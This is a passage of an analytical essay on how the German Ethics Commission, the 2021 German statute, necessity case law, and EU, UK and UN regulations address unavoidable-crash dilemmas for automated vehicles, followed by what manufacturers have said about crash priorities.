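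The commission adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose a rule of hitting the smaller group cuts the yearly risk of death from 5 in a million to 2 for people who usually walk in groups, but raises it from 5 to 6 for people who usually walk alone. The rule fails the condition even if fewer people die overall. Read literally, the condition would also exclude a rule that helped everybody but helped cyclists most. The commission probably meant only that the programming must not raise anyone's risk.

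Even so, the commission rejects the conclusion that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. It allows that the answer may differ when several people are already in imminent danger and the choice is only how many of them to save. Its members could not agree on such cases and recommended further study.

This goes against the usual verdict on Switch. The man on the side track is in no danger until the bystander throws the switch, so turning the trolley sacrifices him for the five. The undecided case is more like a car sliding on ice towards four people in the road that can still steer enough to hit one of them instead of the other three.

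The commission is less clear about passengers. It imagines a car on a hillside road that can either hit several children playing on the road or drive over a cliff. A human driver could choose to die, but a program would make that choice for him, and the commission holds that nobody may impose a duty of self-sacrifice on a car's user. It also holds that people involved in traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not. The commission does not explain whether the children count as uninvolved. If they do, the two principles conflict.

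### What the 2021 statute requires

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), to let vehicles without drivers operate in approved areas. Such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives the highest priority to human life.
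3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

A car must therefore hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian, and it must not choose between two pedestrians by age. But these requirements don't settle whether it should hit one person or five. The first requirement seems to favour hitting one, since this reduces harm, and the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. But manufacturers and courts must read the statute in line with the constitution, which, in the commission's view, forbids sacrificing one person to save five.

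The statute contains neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor any ranking of passengers and pedestrians. Another clause requires the vehicle to refuse a remote supervisor's instruction if the manoeuvre would endanger road users or uninvolved people. The drafters therefore had the concept of uninvolved people available but did not use it in the clause on unavoidable harm.

The German government gave its reasons in its bill to parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It wanted to follow the commission and to respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It thought that any attempt to regulate individual dilemmas would leave gaps, and that a general rule was a better framework for programming. That is reasonable, but a general rule could also cover the choice between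 five people and one, since that is a type of dilemma rather than an individual case. The government did not propose such a rule.

The Act may at least help show how often dilemmas happen. The vehicle's keeper must store data such as position, speed and acceleration whenever the vehicle has an accident, comes close to one or swerves unexpectedly. But the required data do not include the other paths the motion planner considered, which investigators would need to establish whether the car had a choice.

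### Necessity in the courts

Under rule 8, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Lawyers would say the driver has no justification, which would make the act permissible, but may have an excuse, which would only mean that we should not blame them, perhaps because of the pressure they were under.

This distinction is a main theme of Filippo Santoni de Sio's 2017 article "Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity". The doctrine covers people who break the law to prevent something worse, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Santoni de Sio reconstructs its principles from British and American law and asks which could guide crash programming. These principles include a ban on intentional killing outside self-defence and the idea that some goods, such as lives and property, can't be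 measured on a common scale. People's obligations, responsibilities, rights and authority also limit what they may do in an emergency.

The difference between justification and excuse may be the most useful part of the law for crash programming. A manufacturer cannot claim that it panicked, as a driver can, so it needs a justification, and courts have rarely accepted one for killing an innocent person.

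In the 1884 case of the shipwrecked sailors, Lord Coleridge rejected necessity as a defence to murder, asking "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" The sailors had killed the weakest person aboard and used his body for food, so the judgment agrees with the usual verdicts on Transplant and Footbridge. They served only six months in prison, which suggests that the authorities saw some excuse for the killing.

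In 2000, by contrast, an English court allowed doctors to separate conjoined twins even though the operation would kill the weaker one. Lord Justice Brooke set three conditions for necessity: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the harm it does must not be out of proportion to the harm it avoids. He distinguished the case from the sailors' case partly because the doctors did not have to choose a victim. The weaker twin depended on her sister's heart and could not survive for long whatever they did. The ruling is hardly a precedent for cars, because the pedestrian in a vehicle dilemma would usually live if the car did not hit him.

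American lawyers have come closer to Switch. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, has a general defence for people who choose the lesser evil. Its commentary gives the example of someone who breaches a dike and floods a farm, killing the people there, to save a town. The commentary would allow the defence because the law against homicide exists to save lives, and this act saves more lives than it takes. The example is much like Kamm's flood case, but the commentary's reasoning depends only on the number of lives, so taken alone it would also permit pushing the man off the footbridge.

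The German judgment on the hijacked plane departs furthest from the trolley verdicts. The passengers would probably have died within minutes anyway, and shooting down the plane would not have used them as the man in Footbridge is used, because it would have saved the people on the ground even if the plane had carried no passengers. The court therefore counted more acts as treating someone as an instrument than the doctrine of double effect does. If the state may not kill people who are about to die, it is hard to see how it could approve a car that kills a pedestrian who would otherwise live. But the court ruled only on what a statute may authorise, and left open how the criminal law should treat a pilot who fired.

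For the trolley problem, the commission cites a 1951 article by the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, published 16 years before Foot's. In Welzel's case, a runaway goods train is heading for a full passenger train, and a railwayman diverts it onto a track where it kills a few workers. Many German lawyers think he acts unlawfully but should be excused, an answer that trolley surveys rarely offer.

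### European, British and United Nations rules

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 applies to type approval, the official check that a vehicle model must pass before sale. Its ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics is almost the same as the one in the German statute. It also forbids a car to subordinate the lives of people outside it to the lives of those inside. The autonomous SUV in Berkey's example therefore could not lawfully cross the road to protect its occupant at the expense of the people in the small car. The clause does not forbid a car to put people outside first.

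Under another, less strictly worded clause, the car's strategy should take road users' vulnerability into account. This is easy to apply to a cyclist but harder to apply to an 80-year-old, who is more likely than a 30-year-old to die in the same collision, because age is also a personal characteristic. It is also unclear whether a helmet counts as a personal characteristic. If it does, the regulation forbids the car in Goodall's example from aiming at the motorcyclist who wears one. Otherwise, the regulation might allow it.

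The regulation covers few vehicles for now. It took effect with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, and in March 2026 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted this limit only for cars that park themselves. The amendment did not change the clauses on dilemmas.

An expert group that included Bonnefon and Santoni de Sio advised the European Commission on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles in a 2020 report. The group doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. It proposed instead that this behaviour is acceptable if it results from the way the car distributes risk all the time, provided this makes roads safer and reduces inequalities between groups such as drivers and cyclists. The report therefore treats dilemmas as part of ordinary risk policy. Its advice has no legal force.

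Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule for dilemmas. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

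Comparison with a careful human driver helps in judging an automated vehicle's speed or following distance, but not its forced choice between harms. English courts make allowances for drivers who have to act in "the agony of the moment", so they seldom need to decide what the right choice would have been. In 2018 the Law Commissions, whose work led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, asked the public whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement to avoid a collision. A rule on that question would have been more helpful than the careful-driver standard.

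Many countries apply United Nations rules directly. One of these rules, UN Regulation 157, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Hölzer reports that such a car may swerve to avoid a collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users. The swerve also must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

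The regulation's second condition resolves many dilemmas, although the regulation does not mention them. In Nyholm and Smids's example, the car may not escape the truck by hitting the pedestrian on the pavement, even though the car is carrying five people. Hölzer thinks that Regulation 157 and the German statute both aim to minimise harm. That is true of most crashes, but when a car could save five people by hitting one, the statute's first requirement favours swerving, while Regulation 157 forbids it.

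The newest rules are more general. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It has two versions because countries belong to two different agreements. Both require the manufacturer to show, with a safety case (a documented argument supported by evidence), that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

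Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft of one version. The system's driving must not cause a collision, and when the system cannot avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". A car can meet this requirement in a single collision by braking, but the requirement gives no guidance on choosing between two collisions, such as a mild one with three people and a severe one with one person. The draft also sets no numerical requirements.

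The other version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a drafting record from GlobalAutoRegs, records one dispute about whose interests should count. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals among "other road users", and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss it further.

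If a car can save five people only by steering into one who is in no danger, the texts have these implications:

| Text | Binding in December 2026? | Addresses dilemmas? | Five people or one |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | No | Yes | Do not sacrifice the one |
| German statute, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No express rule |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No express rule |
| European expert group, 2020 | No | Yes, as part of risk policy | Depends on how the car distributes risk |
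| UK Act, 2024 | Yes, but not fully in operation | No | No rule |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, for Level 3 lane keeping | Not by name | Do not steer into the one |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet | Only a duty to reduce severity | No rule |

### What manufacturers have said

The best-known controversy began in October 2016, when Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes's manager of driver assistance and active safety, told *Car and Driver* that if you know you can save at least one person, you should "save the one in the car". He argued that sacrificing the occupants might not save the people outside, so the car should protect those it could definitely save. Many people, however, took his remark to mean that Mercedes valued its customers above pedestrians.

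This argument is weak as a general rule, because occupants often survive crashes at speeds that kill pedestrians, and in those cases hitting a wall is less likely to kill someone. Daimler, which owned Mercedes, soon disowned von Hugo's remark. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that it had made no decision in favour of occupants. Since 2022, the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles has ruled out putting occupants first, which is the policy people thought von Hugo was describing.

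Other companies have stated priorities that are easier to defend. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2015 that its cars would try hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then stationary objects. In 2017, the Israeli company Mobileye published safety rules, including one that requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. This rule is similar to Regulation 157, and it does not cover cases in which every way of avoiding one accident would cause another.

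Nuro had an unusually easy choice because its small delivery vehicles carried no people. In a 2018 safety report, the company said that its vehicle could prioritize people and occupied vehicles over its own contents. An unoccupied vehicle can hit a wall to avoid a person, and only the vehicle and its cargo are lost. Rule 7 of the German commission would require this. But having no occupants does not help if the choice is between two pedestrians. Nuro has also since moved into passenger transport, agreeing in July 2025 to supply the software for robotaxis that Lucid would build and Uber would offer to riders.

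In 2025 and 2026, developers talked mostly about overall safety. In October 2025, Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told an interviewer that she thought society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi, and that the company planned on the assumption that such a crash would happen. After the collision with the child in Santa Monica, Waymo compared its car with an attentive human driver, much as the British and UN rules do. Waymo did not say in either statement how its cars would choose between two people.

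### Cases, constitutions and engineering

Trolley cases helped put the subject on the German commission's agenda, and its report discusses them by name. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asks Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, whether a car should hit a child or an older person. The headline quotes his view that "programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The commission's ban on personal distinctions fits the constitutional principle that everyone has equal dignity, and its ban on offsetting victims follows the judgment on the hijacked plane. The commission did not arrive at these bans by collecting people's verdicts on such cases.

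That judgment was partly about an imagined case, because the air force had not shot down any passenger plane under the law and the judges had to consider what doing so would mean. They reasoned from a principle to a verdict on the case, whereas Kamm tests her principles against intuitive verdicts on cases. A German lawyer who found the result counterintuitive could criticise the judgment, but could not treat that intuition as a reason for the legislature to ignore the ruling.

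Engineering limits had more influence on rule 7. The commission recognised that damaging property to avoid injuring someone might hurt more people, for example by causing an oil spill from a road tanker or cutting off a large city's electricity. It kept the simple rule anyway, because a car could follow it with existing technology and it would prevent harm in most cases. Such counterexamples would be a reason to revise a principle in moral theory, but for a regulator, a rule that is occasionally wrong can be better than a more accurate one that no car can apply.

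Regulation 157 seems to draw even less on trolley cases or constitutional law. Its conditions are what we would expect from engineers trying to keep a car from turning one crash into another, and they fit the safety argument for braking by default. Yet it is the only binding text discussed here that clearly prohibits a car from steering into one person to save five. The German and EU clauses that address dilemmas leave that question open.
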